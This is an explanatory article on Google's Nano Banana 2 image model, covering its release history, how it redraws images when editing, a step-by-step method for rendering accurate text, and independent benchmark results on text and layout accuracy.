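# Text rendering, translation and photo restoration in Google's Nano Banana 2

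## The Nano Banana models and what Google claimed for them

Nano Banana 2 is a Google AI model that makes pictures from written requests and edits pictures that users upload. Google released it on 26 February 2026 under the official name Gemini 3.1 Flash Image. Gemini is Google's family of general AI models. "Flash" marks the faster and cheaper versions, and "Pro" marks the larger ones.

Some of the tasks people give the model require more exactness than ordinary image generation. Text rendering means drawing specified words in an image, with correct spelling and legible letters. In-image translation replaces the words in a picture with their translation and keeps the rest of the picture the same. Restoration removes damage, blur, noise or fading from a photograph, and users often combine it with colorization, which adds color to a black-and-white photograph. A picture can look excellent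 and still fail at any of these tasks if, for example, a sign is misspelled or a restored face has someone else's features.

### The models and their names

The line began in late August 2025 with Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, better known as Nano Banana. It brought more than 10 million new users to the Gemini app within weeks, according to *Nano Banana 2 Ups Performance/Price*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Nano Banana Pro followed on 20 November 2025. In *Build with Nano Banana Pro, our Gemini 3 Pro Image model*, Fortin and Raisinghani presented it to developers as a higher-fidelity model, built on Gemini 3 Pro, that cost more and was slower than the first model.

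The version numbers can mislead. Nano Banana 2 is numbered 3.1 but is based on Gemini 3 Flash, according to *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), its model card from Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. A model card is a developer's short official description of a model. Nano Banana 2 Lite, an even faster and cheaper version, is based on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image*.

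| Common name | Official name | Release | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | August 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Nano Banana Pro | Gemini 3 Pro Image | 20 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| Nano Banana 2 | Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | 26 February 2026 | Gemini 3 Flash |
| Nano Banana 2 Lite | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image | 30 June 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
| Nano Banana 2.1 | Gemini Nano Banana 2.1 | 6 October 2026 | Gemini 3.6 Flash |

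Google calls Nano Banana 2.1 an update to Nano Banana 2 in its developer changelog, but the change is larger than the version number suggests. Gemini 3.6 Flash derives from Gemini 3.5 Flash, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), so the two image models use different generations of base model. A test of Nano Banana 2 is therefore only weak evidence about 2.1.

### What Google claimed in February 2026

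The launch announcement, *Nano Banana 2* (Raisinghani, 2026), claimed that the model could generate "accurate, legible text for marketing mockups or greeting cards" and could translate and localize text within an image. Localization means adapting a picture to another country, which may change its scenery, people or units as well as its words.

Raisinghani's example of translation was a small illustrated sign asking visitors to observe native wildlife from a distance. A second prompt then told the model to move the concept to an Indian setting and translate all the text into Hindi. This is a demanding request but a poor test of in-image translation, because the prompt also changed the setting, so the result can't show whether the model is able to change the words and leave everything else alone. The Global Ad Localizer, a demonstration app that Google released for developers on the same day,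 is a poor test for the same reason. *Build with Nano Banana 2, our best image generation and editing model* (Fortin and Alessio, 2026) describes it as adapting an advertisement's visuals along with its language. Google had demonstrated translation on its own three months earlier with Nano Banana Pro, when Fortin and Raisinghani gave the model a picture of drink cans and asked it only to translate to French.

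The claim about accuracy was also modest. Fortin and Alessio promised "more reliable text rendering" than in previous Flash image models, which include the first Nano Banana but not Nano Banana Pro. Raisinghani still recommended Pro for work that needs the greatest factual accuracy. *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image*, Google's API page for the model, lists improved rendering of international text, again a relative claim.

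Google published no score for text rendering with these claims. The model card lists text rendering among the capabilities Google DeepMind evaluated, but the published results cover overall preference, visual quality, infographics and several kinds of editing. The card also lists weaknesses with small text, long paragraphs and full pages.

The launch announcement does not mention photo restoration, although Fortin and Raisinghani had listed it in November 2025 among the things people were doing with the first Nano Banana. They made no promise about how faithful the restored photographs would be. The editing scores in the model card also have no category for restoration. Restoring a photograph with Nano Banana 2 therefore relies on its general editing ability, and Google has given no figure for how well that works on old photographs.

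On launch day, Google began rolling out Nano Banana 2 in the Gemini app, where it replaced Nano Banana Pro as the default image model, and in Search, through AI Mode and the visual search tool Lens. Google extended the Search version to 141 more countries and territories and eight more languages. The model also became the default image generator in Flow, Google's creative studio, and began to power suggestions in Google Ads. Developers got a preview version through the Gemini API (which lets other software use Google's models), AI Studio and Vertex AI. Google marks the output with SynthID, an invisible watermark, and with Content Credentials, a record, attached to the file, of how AI was used.

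### How a prompt and a photograph become a new picture

Nano Banana 2 is a multimodal model, meaning that one network handles text, images, audio and video. Google has published few details of how the model works, but those details fit the general design of multimodal models.

In that design, software first splits the prompt into tokens, short pieces of text that it represents as lists of numbers. An encoder turns patches of the uploaded photograph into lists of numbers that summarize their contents. The network then processes the two together, so it can link the word "sign" in the prompt to the patches that show the sign. Before drawing, Nano Banana 2 can also generate reasoning about the request. Fortin and Alessio describe a setting for this, the thinking level, which is minimal by default and can be raised to high. The model can also search the web for facts or reference images. The network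 then produces a numerical description of the new picture, and a renderer converts it into pixels. In many image generators the renderer is a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and removes it step by step until a picture remains. Google has not disclosed what kind of renderer Nano Banana 2 uses.

When a model of this kind edits an image, it redraws the whole image. A person who retypes a shop sign in an ordinary image editor changes only the pixels inside the selected area. A generative model also redraws the wall around the sign, which looks the same only because training has made the network good at reproducing its input. A developer could paste the original pixels back over the areas that were not meant to change, but Google has not said that it does so.

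Redrawing loses detail because the numerical summary is much smaller than the picture. Google DeepMind puts the limit for an output image at about 4,000 tokens, while an image of 4096 by 4096 pixels contains nearly 17 million pixels. If the renderer worked only from the tokens, each would stand for about 4,000 pixels. The real ratio may be lower, since the renderer may also have direct access to the uploaded photograph. Even then, it has to fill gaps with details typical of brick, leaves or skin. Small print, distant faces and patterned cloth are most at risk, and the substitutes can be hard to spot because they are plausible.

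Ambiguous requests also cause unwanted changes. A prompt to make an old portrait look new leaves unclear whether a line on the cheek is a crease in the paper or a scar, and the network tends to treat it as whichever was more common in its training examples. Because sampling is partly random, the same prompt and photograph can also give different results.

Google acknowledges the problem in general terms. It warns in the model card for Nano Banana 2 that people and characters do not always stay consistent between the input and the output, and that the model sometimes confuses left and right. When Google moved its image app Google Pics to Nano Banana 2.1 in November 2026, it said the new model made fewer unrequested changes to surrounding subjects. Gangwar (2026) noted in *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text* that such changes are a common fault of AI image editors. Google's claim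 is believable for a design like this one, but eliminating the changes entirely would require some mechanism that locks the untouched pixels.

Outsiders can learn little more than this from the design. For the architecture and training data, the model card refers readers to the card of the base model. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) describes that base, Gemini 3 Flash, as a multimodal reasoning model that builds on Gemini 3 Pro. DeepLearning.AI's article identifies the base as a mixture-of-experts transformer, which sends each token through only some of its parts. The article lists the architectural details, parameter count, training data and methods, and renderer as undisclosed. Finding out which details survive an edit therefore requires comparing outputs with originals.

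### Reading an Elo score

Most published comparisons of these models use Elo scores, a rating system that began in chess. A rater looks at two models' answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. From many such choices a statistician calculates a rating for each model. If model A has the rating Ra and model B the rating Rb, the usual formula for A's expected share of wins is

expected share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

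If A and B have equal ratings, raters should prefer A half the time. If A leads by 200 points, (Rb − Ra)/400 is −0.5, 10 to the power −0.5 is about 0.316, and 1 divided by 1.316 is about 0.76, so raters should prefer A about 76% of the time.

On the model card's measure of overall preference for newly generated images, Nano Banana 2 scored 1073, Nano Banana Pro 1021 and the first Nano Banana 942. If Google DeepMind used the usual Elo scale, raters would prefer Nano Banana 2 to Pro in about 57% of comparisons and to the first model in about 68%.

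Only the gaps within one table carry meaning. The scale has no natural zero, and a rating depends on which rivals took part and which prompts the raters saw. DeepLearning.AI's article reports scores from two independent leaderboards, Arena.ai and Artificial Analysis, soon after the launch. Beside the model card's figures without added thinking and search, they look like this:

| Table | Nano Banana 2 | Nano Banana Pro | Gap |
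|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, overall preference | 1073 | 1021 | +52 |
| Arena.ai, new images | 1280 | 1238 | +42 |
| Artificial Analysis, new images | 1264 | 1220 | +44 |
| Google DeepMind, general editing | 1047 | 1051 | −4 |
| Arena.ai, editing (with web search) | 1401 | 1398 | +3 |
| Artificial Analysis, editing | 1233 | 1250 | −17 |

Nano Banana 2's scores of 1073 in Google's own test and 1280 on Arena.ai are not directly comparable, so the gap between it and Pro is a better guide. For new images, Nano Banana 2 leads Pro by a similar margin in each test. For editing, the two models are nearly level. The 4-point difference in Google DeepMind's table is smaller than the stated margins of error (9 and 10 points), and the Arena.ai score was preliminary, with around 3,000 votes. Translating a sign and repairing a photograph are both edits, so the editing scores are more relevant to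 them than the lead in image generation.

An Elo score also measures preference rather than correctness. A rater may well choose the better-looking poster and overlook a typo in it.

### Where things stood in December 2026

Nano Banana 2 was a preview for its first three months, until Google made it and Nano Banana Pro generally available on 28 May 2026. Google scheduled the two preview versions to shut down on 25 June and released Nano Banana 2 Lite on 30 June. On 6 October it released Nano Banana 2.1. Google said the new model had better visual quality, followed prompts more closely, rendered text better and kept characters more consistent over several rounds of editing, at similar speed and cost.

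On the same day, Google deprecated Nano Banana 2, meaning it advised developers to move to the successor. Reports had given 29 October 2026 as the earliest shutdown date, but Google wrote in its changelog on 6 October that it had not announced a date. In mid-October, Google still listed Nano Banana 2 as a stable model alongside 2.1.

No shutdown notice seems to have followed. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a third-party copy of Google's announcements, records the retirement of several other Gemini models between 27 October and 3 December 2026, but not of Nano Banana 2. This is decent evidence that Google had not announced a shutdown in its release notes, but it does not prove that the model was still running, because Google keeps a separate page for deprecations.

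Google has retired some of its text models by redirecting requests to other models. From 1 December 2026, for instance, it automatically routed requests for Gemini 2.5 Flash to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. If Google does the same with Nano Banana 2, developers who need the original model will still get images when they request it by name, but from a different model.

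## Putting accurate text into an image

Garbled lettering used to be one of the easiest ways to recognize an AI picture. Tom's Guide's *Gemini 3 solved one of the biggest issues for AI image generators* compares the text on older AI-made posters and T-shirts to "a giant smudge of hieroglyphics". The usual explanation is that early image generators learned letters as visual patterns and learned little about spelling. A small error in shape that would go unnoticed in a leaf can turn an R into a B.

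When Google released Nano Banana Pro in November 2025, a spokesperson said it was better at planning the text's position, its lettering and its relation to the rest of the picture before drawing the final image (*Google Tackles AI's Spelling Problem in New Image Generation Model*, a Bloomberg story in Deccan Chronicle). Google now describes a similar process for the Gemini 3 image models in general. They draw up to two interim images to test the composition, and the last of these becomes the finished picture. Developers can't switch the process off. Such planning probably helps with layout, but it's less clear whether it also helps with spelling, because a well-placed title can still have a letter missing.

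### The procedure

Google's advice on text is spread over several guides. Put in order, it amounts to seven steps.

1. Write the exact wording before asking for a picture. Google's *Nano Banana image generation*, the developer guide to these models, advises generating the text first and then requesting an image that contains it. Google Cloud's *Gemini image generation limitations* gives the same order. Google doesn't explain why this works better, but one benefit is obvious: the user can fix the wording while it is still plain text, and then has something to proofread the picture against.

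2. Put the wording in quotation marks, as Google DeepMind's *Nano Banana*, a short prompt guide, recommends. The marks separate the words to draw from the instructions about them. A prompt that only asks for "a poster with a catchy headline" leaves the headline to the model. It can also help to add "No other text", as Google did in a sample prompt for a magazine cover, because image models tend to fill empty corners with invented captions. This is an exception to Google's general advice to describe what should be there ("an empty street") instead of what shouldn't ("no cars").

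3. Say where each piece of text goes and what the lettering looks like. Google's *7 tips to get the most out of Nano Banana Pro* has a compact example, which asks for the headline "URBAN EXPLORER" in a bold, white, sans-serif font at the top. Davaajav and Chinoy (2026), in *The ultimate Nano Banana prompting guide*, also suggest naming a font, and their sample advertisement has one line each in Brush Script, Impact and Century Gothic. A font name is probably only a description of a style, since the model draws the letters and doesn't load a font file. Anyone who needs a company's exact typeface should add the text in other software.

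4. Choose the resolution and the thinking level. Nano Banana 2 draws at 1K by default, which is about a million pixels, and also offers 512px, 2K and 4K. More pixels give small letters more room. Fortin and Alessio recommend the high thinking level for complex prompts, where they say it makes the model follow instructions more closely. A poster with four blocks of text is a reasonable case for it, and a one-word logo probably isn't, especially as Google bills developers for the thinking. Nano Banana 2.1 adds a medium level and uses it by default.

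5. Generate the picture, ideally more than once. Results vary from run to run, so one version may have a spelling error that another lacks. Google DeepMind suggests asking for several variations in one prompt, although Google warns that the model doesn't always deliver the number requested.

6. Proofread the picture against the wording from the first step. Google warns in its tips for Nano Banana Pro that small text and accurate spelling may not work perfectly. It is best to enlarge the picture to full size and compare it with the source character by character, because a reader who already knows what a sign should say tends to see the right word. Numbers need particular care. A misspelled word usually looks odd, but a wrong digit in a phone number looks fine.

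7. Correct one error at a time. Vernade, in *Nano-Banana Pro*, a guide from Google's AI team, calls this "Edit, Don't Re-roll": if a picture is 80% right, ask for the specific change and don't start again. The request should name the wrong text and the right text, and tell the model to keep everything else the same.

The model redraws the whole image for every edit, so correcting the date can introduce an error in the address. The user therefore has to proofread all the text again after each correction. Making one change at a time shows which edit caused a new error, and saving every version lets the user go back to an earlier one.

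For layouts that are hard to describe in words, Vernade suggests uploading a hand-drawn sketch that shows where the text and objects should go. The advice is for Pro, but a sketch would also get around Nano Banana 2's occasional confusion of left and right. However, Google DeepMind lists "persistent ink" among the model's weaknesses when it edits from doodles, meaning that the user's pen strokes can remain in the finished picture.

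### Small text

The model card for Nano Banana 2 describes text rendering as poor for small text (often blurry at 1K), long paragraphs, and text that fills a page. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) lists the same weaknesses in the same words. Switching to Pro, which Google recommends for professional work, is therefore no guarantee against any of these failures. The two models may still fail at different rates, since Google DeepMind may have copied the entry from one card to the next.

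Small text fails because there aren't enough pixels to form the letters. The size of the problem is easy to estimate. Take a poster 24 inches wide and 36 inches high, with a line of small print in 24-point type. A point is 1/72 of an inch, and a lowercase letter such as x is roughly half as tall as the nominal type size. The letters in the small print are therefore about 12 points high, or one sixth of an inch. To convert this to pixels:

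letter height in pixels = image height in pixels × (letter height / poster height)

In this 2:3 format, Google gives the image height as 1,264 pixels at 1K, so the small letters are 1,264 × (1/6) / 36, or about 6 pixels high. The same calculation for larger lettering and higher resolutions gives these heights:

| Text on the poster | Letter height in print | 1K | 2K | 4K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Title (capitals) | 3 inches | 105 pixels | 211 pixels | 421 pixels |
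| Date (capitals) | 1 inch | 35 pixels | 70 pixels | 140 pixels |
| Address (capitals) | 3/4 inch | 26 pixels | 53 pixels | 105 pixels |
| Small print (lowercase) | 1/6 inch | 6 pixels | 12 pixels | 23 pixels |

A lowercase e needs at least five rows of pixels, three for its horizontal strokes and two for the gaps between them. At 1K, an e in the poster's bottom line is about six pixels high, so a slight blur can close a gap and make it look like an o or a c. 2K leaves some room for blur, and 4K leaves plenty. At 512px, the letter would be about three pixels high, too few to form an e. The title is large enough to read at every setting, so a poster can look fine as a thumbnail even when its bottom line is unreadable.

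At a given resolution, the number of pixels in a letter depends on how much of the picture's height it takes up, regardless of the paper size. Doubling the small print to 48 points at 1K therefore gives it as many pixels as keeping it at 24 points and moving to 2K. For people who can't change the resolution, the only fix within the model is to make the lettering larger. Google's *Introducing Nano Banana 2 in Gemini app* (2026) lists the resolution as 1K for free users and 2K for paying users.

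The amount of information in an image also grows more slowly than its pixel count. In Google's table of image sizes, a 4K image from Nano Banana 2 has 16 times as many pixels as a 1K image but only 2.25 times as many tokens (2,520 against 1,120). The token counts may partly be a billing convention, but if they reflect what the network produces, higher resolution makes letters legible but may do much less to make them correct.

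Choosing a high resolution from the start is also safer. Google's apps have menus for upscaling a finished picture to 2K or 4K, but if the small print is already blurred, the model has to infer the words and may get them wrong.

### Long paragraphs and full pages

Long text is harder to render without errors because each word is another chance for a mistake. Suppose, for illustration, that a model draws 99.5% of words correctly and its errors are independent. The chance that a text of n words has no errors is then 0.995 to the power n, which is about 95% for a 10-word headline, 78% for a 50-word paragraph and 37% for a 200-word page.

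Errors in a paragraph are also harder to find. Besides misspellings, the proofreader has to look for words that the model dropped, repeated or swapped for similar ones. A skipped line can go unnoticed if the remaining text still reads smoothly. The best fix is to shorten the text. Most posters and diagrams don't need paragraphs, and a few labels of two or three words each are easier to draw and check.

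Google has made stronger claims about text rendering in its marketing than in its model cards. When Google launched Nano Banana Pro, it praised the model's legible text "whether you're looking for a short tagline or a long paragraph", as quoted in BGR's *Nano Banana Pro Is Out, And Its AI Infographics Are Going Viral*. The model card from the same month lists long paragraphs as a weakness. Both can be true if Pro was better than its rivals and still unreliable, but the model card is the better guide for someone about to print leaflets.

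A full page combines both problems, since it has many words, usually in small type. One remedy is to split it into several pictures, each with short text and larger letters, and arrange them side by side. The other is to have the model make only the artwork and type the words in a design program. Google has a prompt template for backgrounds where text will be added later. Its example puts a single red maple leaf in the bottom-right corner of an empty off-white canvas. Typed text is sharp at any size, uses the exact font and stays editable, so this is the best choice for contracts, ingredient lists and anything else where one wrong character matters.

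### A poster from start to finish

Here is how the procedure might go for the 24-by-36-inch poster, advertising an invented festival. The wording comes first:

- Title: HARBOR LIGHTS
- Date: Saturday, 12 June 2027
- Address: Pier 4, 210 Quay Street
- Small print: Free entry. No dogs. Rain date: Sunday, 13 June.

This is also the time to check a calendar, because the model may faithfully copy a wrong weekday. The prompt then gives each line its place and lettering:

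> Create a vertical poster for a harbor festival, with paper lanterns over calm water at night. Put the title "HARBOR LIGHTS" at the top in large, bold, white sans-serif capitals. Center "Saturday, 12 June 2027" below it in medium white sans-serif lettering. Put "Pier 4, 210 Quay Street" below that in the same style, slightly smaller. Add a plain dark band along the bottom with one line of small white text that reads "Free entry. No dogs. Rain date: Sunday, 13 June." Do not include any other text.

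The plain band keeps lanterns and ripples from appearing behind the smallest letters. A developer would choose a 2:3 format, 4K resolution and the high thinking setting. At 4K, the small print has about 23 pixels per letter, compared with 6 at the default resolution.

If the picture comes back with the address as "201 Quay Street", the follow-up prompt would be: "In the address line, change '201' to '210'. Keep everything else exactly the same." Developers should set the format and resolution again for this request, as Google's sample code does for a follow-up edit. All four lines then need another check.

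If the small print is still wrong after two or three attempts, further edits may damage the correct lines for little gain. The user can ask the model to remove the small print and leave the dark band empty, then add the line in a design program. Someone using the free Gemini app, with its 1K limit, might as well do this from the start.

### What people have made

Many of the best-known examples of text-heavy images come from Nano Banana Pro. BGR collected posts from the model's first two days, 20 and 21 November 2025. One user, Travis Davids, generated a detailed menu in a single attempt, found no spelling mistakes, and declared long text "officially solved". Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, asked for an absurdly complicated flowchart on how to toast bread. He found the text clear and the logic coherent, though "not absolutely perfect". Others turned a paper on protein stability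 into a visual summary, a Wikipedia biography into an infographic, and various subjects into annotated diagrams.

These posts show what Pro could do at its best, but not how often it failed, because people share their successes and BGR picked posts that had already drawn thousands of views. A model that gets most menus slightly wrong could still have produced Davids's flawless one.

In its launch material for Nano Banana 2, Google suggests making infographics and diagrams from notes, as well as the greeting cards and marketing mockups. Raisinghani included the prompts for two infographics, one explaining the water cycle and one comparing cumulus, stratus and cirrus clouds, with a bold label for each. Google chose these samples itself, so they are even weaker evidence of reliability than users' posts. They are still sensible examples to copy, since the cloud picture needs only a few large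 words.

Gangwar reported that Google promised cleaner and more accurate text with Nano Banana 2.1 in Google Pics, both in new images and when users edit text in existing ones. The improvement to editing matters for the correction step, where a faulty edit can undo earlier work.

### Correct spelling and correct facts

An infographic with no spelling errors can still be wrong, even when the model has access to a search engine. In Vernade's guide to Nano Banana Pro, one prompt asked for an infographic on the best times to visit US national parks in 2025, using current travel trends from Google Search. A reader commented that the result looked nice but made no sense. Vernade agreed that it mixed a lot of information together, and also advises readers in the guide to double-check everything.

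Google DeepMind lists factuality among the areas where Nano Banana 2 is still limited. Thinking and search seem to help. In the model card's infographics test, which focused on factuality, Nano Banana 2 scored 1074 without them and 1114 with them. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means raters would prefer the version with thinking and search about 56% of the time. This is a small improvement, so the output still needs checking.

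Proofreading can't catch factual errors if the model also supplied the facts, because there is no source text to compare with. In one of the posts BGR collected, Derya Unutmaz, a physician, asked Pro only for a cartoon of a T cell's activation and signaling, and the model supplied the details. Unutmaz, who had the training to judge the result, called it perfect, but a student using the same prompt couldn't tell whether it was accurate.

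It is safer to settle the facts in the first step, along with the wording. The user writes out every label and figure from a reliable source, or uploads the document that contains them, and asks the model only to arrange them. The drawing itself still needs checking, because an arrow can point the wrong way, a correctly spelled label can be beside the wrong organ, and a bar marked 40% can be taller than one marked 60%.

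## How accurately the models write text

Testers measure text accuracy in several ways, each of which misses some kinds of error. Some ask people which of two pictures they prefer. Others use software that reads the letters and compares them with the requested words. Most recent tests of Nano Banana 2 show the picture to an AI model, which answers questions about it or scores it.

In independent tests, Nano Banana 2 copies words from a prompt about as accurately as Nano Banana Pro, but in one large test it does worse than Pro when it has to work out the content itself. The "Pro capabilities" that Google advertised in the subtitle of its launch announcement therefore include copying text accurately, but not always working out what the text should say.

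### Google's scores

When Google DeepMind evaluated Nano Banana Pro in November 2025, human raters compared its pictures with those of four other models. Pro ran with web search switched on. The tests closest to text gave these Elo scores:

| Test | Nano Banana Pro | Nano Banana | GPT-Image 1 (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text rendering | 1198 ± 18 | 997 ± 10 | 1150 ± 14 |
| Text editing | 1202 ± 23 | 1001 ± 10 | 996 ± 14 |
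| Chart editing | 1209 ± 18 | 971 ± 10 | 994 ± 16 |
| Infographics | 1268 ± 17 | 1162 ± 11 | 1087 ± 12 |

Pro leads the first Nano Banana by 201 points in both text rendering and text editing. On the usual Elo scale, raters would prefer Pro about 76% of the time. Its lead in general image generation is only 57 points, which corresponds to a preference rate of about 58%, so text was one of the main improvements.

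GPT-Image 1 was only 48 points behind Pro at drawing text but 206 points behind at editing text. Drawing and editing seem to be separate skills, so a model that makes good posters may still be bad at fixing a typo in one.

These scores don't measure how often Pro makes mistakes. If one model misspells three words on every poster and another misspells one, raters will probably prefer the second, even though every poster it makes still needs a correction before printing.

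Google DeepMind published no text rendering score for Nano Banana 2. The nearest result comes from the infographics test, which focused on factuality:

| Model | Score | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana 2 with thinking and search | 1114 ± 14 | 1100–1128 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 1102 ± 13 | 1089–1115 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 1074 ± 12 | 1062–1086 |
| GPT-Image 1.5 (OpenAI) | 985 ± 12 | 973–997 |
| Nano Banana | 881 ± 13 | 868–894 |

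If the errors in two scores are independent, the margin of error on their difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins. For Pro and the plain version of Nano Banana 2, that is √(13² + 12²), or about 18 points. Pro leads by 28, so it was probably better. With thinking and search, Nano Banana 2 is 12 points ahead of Pro, but the margin is about 19, so either could be better. Thinking and search added 40 points to Nano Banana 2's score, well outside the margin of about 18. The first Nano Banana is far behind the others, even allowing for the margins.

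The reliability of the 28-point gap is uncertain because the model card doesn't define "±". If it marks a 95% confidence interval, the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but if it marks one standard error, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in nine. The card also doesn't specify whether Pro had search switched on for this test. It is unclear whether people or an automatic rater judged the results, because Google DeepMind used people for most comparisons but an automatic rater for factuality.

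Scores from the two cards aren't comparable, so the missing text score can't be worked out by combining them. For example, Pro's lead over the first Nano Banana on infographics was 106 points in November and 221 in February.

### Nano Banana 2 against Pro

Outside researchers Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared the two models directly in *BizGenEval*, which tested 26 image models on slides, web pages, posters, charts and scientific figures. They wrote 100 prompts for each of four capabilities: text, layout, attributes (such as colors and the number of icons) and knowledge.

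The text prompts come from real designs and give the exact wording to draw. One describes an infographic on reasons to get up early, with a three-line title and several headed paragraphs. Each picture is then checked with ten easy yes/no questions, mostly about prominent features, and ten hard ones about fine detail. For the infographic, the questions include whether a paragraph reads exactly as requested and whether "much-needed" has its hyphen.

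The researchers scored the easy and hard questions separately, with this formula:

score = max(0, 1 − 0.2 × number of failed questions)

A picture that fails two of the ten hard questions scores 60%, and one that fails five or more scores zero. The results, as percentages, were:

| Capability | Pro, hard | Nano Banana 2, hard | Pro, easy | Nano Banana 2, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 86.4 | 83.4 | 95.0 | 94.6 |
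| Layout | 72.2 | 68.4 | 91.2 | 91.0 |
| Attributes | 65.6 | 57.4 | 92.2 | 91.6 |
| Knowledge | 82.6 | 64.6 | 96.2 | 93.0 |
| Average | 76.7 | 68.5 | 93.7 | 92.5 |

Little of Pro's overall lead on the hard questions, 76.7 to 68.5, comes from text. The gaps between the models' scores in the four categories add up to 33 points, with 18 from knowledge and only 3 from text.

The text gap looks even smaller when measured in errors. Each failed question deducts 20 points, so Pro's score of 86.4 means about 0.68 failures per picture, and Nano Banana 2's score of 83.4 means about 0.83. Over 100 pictures and 1,000 hard questions, that is roughly 68 failures for Pro and 83 for Nano Banana 2, though the true counts are higher if some pictures failed more than five questions. If the questions were independent trials, chance alone would produce a gap of 15 or more failures about one time in five. On the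 easy questions, the counts are about 25 and 27. The knowledge gap, about 87 failures against 177, is far too large to be due to chance.

The knowledge prompts deliberately leave out facts that the model needs. One asks for a slide on the "elephant toothpaste" experiment, with a balanced chemical equation and a table of catalysts with plausible reaction rates. The prompt doesn't mention that manganese dioxide works faster than yeast, so a model can spell every word correctly and still fail by getting the rates wrong.

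Some of the knowledge gap may come from the default settings. Li, Zeng and colleagues used them for every model, and for Nano Banana 2 they include only minimal thinking. In Google's infographics scores, the plain version trailed Pro but the version with thinking and search didn't, which fits this explanation. Anyone who needs the model to supply facts therefore has good reason to raise the thinking level, though BizGenEval did not test whether that closes the gap.

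Among the five document types, charts had the largest gap between the models on hard questions, with Pro scoring 73.0 and Nano Banana 2 scoring 60.2. These scores combine all four capabilities, and a chart also needs each number in the right place, so the gap doesn't prove that Nano Banana 2 misspells chart labels more often. For a chart with real data, Pro is safer than Nano Banana 2 at default settings, and spreadsheet software is safer than either.

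A second comparison, *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026), found hardly any difference between Nano Banana 2 and Pro. Li, Hu and colleagues, who work at Alibaba, the maker of the Qwen image models, tested 18 models on 1,000 prompts, each in Chinese and English. Their automatic judge marks up to 56 aspects of each picture as a fail (0 points), a pass (60) or excellent (100). On the Chinese prompts, Nano Banana 2 averaged 59.82 and Pro 59.45.

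Only four models reportedly score above 60 on all three of the demanding aspects of text: accuracy, cross-lingual generation and information visualization. The four include Nano Banana 2 but not Pro. This is weak evidence that Nano Banana 2 is at least as good as Pro with text, because Pro may have scored 60 or lower on only one of the three.

Li, Hu and colleagues also had professional annotators rate the models from 1 to 10. Nano Banana 2 received 8.71 overall and Pro 8.63. In the category that covers text rendering, design and storytelling, they received 8.48 and 8.46.

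### Short text

Tests of short text no longer separate good models from mediocre ones, because a model can score almost perfectly on them and still be close to useless for a page of text. The OneIG benchmark, for example, scores text from 0 to 1. *GEMS* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists published English scores of 0.894 for the first Nano Banana and 0.987 for Z-Image, a small open model. Yet on BizGenEval's text prompts, Z-Image scored only 45.0 on the easy questions and 2.8 on the hard ones.

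A model that scores well in one language may not score well in another. The first Nano Banana scored just 0.276 on the Chinese version of OneIG.

LongText-Bench sounds more demanding. An AI model transcribes the text in the picture, and software compares it with the requested text. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), a paper about another image model, reports scores for "Nano-Banana-2.0" of 0.981 in English and 0.949 in Chinese. Google doesn't use that label, and the paper took its figures for rival models from earlier publications, so the scores may belong to an older Google model.

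Even if the scores are for Nano Banana 2, they are weak evidence of how accurately it writes long text. According to *Boogu-Image-0.1*, the metric mainly measures accuracy on texts of under 100 characters, and a picture with visible flaws can still score well. Scores on the English test are also close to the maximum. *Nemotron-Labs-VisualCreation* (2026) lists 98.2% and 98.8% for two other models.

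GEMS, by He and colleagues, describes a system that lets a small image model, Z-Image-Turbo, outscore Nano Banana 2 on GenEval2, a test of objects, counts, positions and similar details. The abstract includes this result, which is easy to mistake for a measure of text accuracy. The paper gives no LongText-Bench score for any Nano Banana model.

GEMS turns the user's request into a checklist and checks each picture against it. If something is wrong, it revises the prompt and tries again, making up to five attempts in all. This raised Z-Image-Turbo's English score on LongText-Bench from 0.912 to 0.952. Checking and correcting pictures may help other models too, but the researchers didn't try the method on Nano Banana 2.

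When He and colleagues had an AI model make general improvements to the prompts, following Google Cloud's prompt guide, the score fell from 0.912 to 0.571. They attribute the drop to the rewriting, which they say damaged the exact wording. Anyone who asks a chatbot to polish an image prompt should check that the words in quotation marks are unchanged.

### Dense layouts

*UltraText Bench* (2026) is the best test of long text. Its 432 prompts, half in English and half in Chinese, describe 24 kinds of scene, including menus, invoices, newspapers and forms. Each prompt supplies all the text, split into four to twelve blocks that each have their own place in the picture.

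An AI judge called Q-Judger, which Alibaba's researchers developed for Qwen-Image-Bench, sees the picture and a full list of what should be in it. Its marks out of 100 go into a combined score: 60% for fidelity (whether the text is correct and complete), 30% for clarity, and 5% each for placement and for how well the lettering fits the scene. These are the combined scores for the English prompts:

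| Difficulty | Average length | Nano Banana 2 | GPT Image 2 | Seedream 5.0 Pro | GPT Image 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 490 characters | 98.82 | 99.73 | 97.72 | 97.28 |
| Very hard | 1,023 characters | 97.32 | 99.58 | 93.63 | 92.32 |
| Extreme | 2,387 characters | 96.82 | 99.36 | 75.36 | 77.21 |

All four models look excellent at the lowest level. From the lowest level to the highest, Nano Banana 2 loses 2 points, while ByteDance's Seedream 5.0 Pro and GPT Image 1.5 lose more than 20. Nano Banana 2 also scores between 95 and 98 in Chinese at every level. *UltraText Bench* didn't test Nano Banana Pro, so it can't show whether Nano Banana 2 writes a full page of text as accurately as Pro does.

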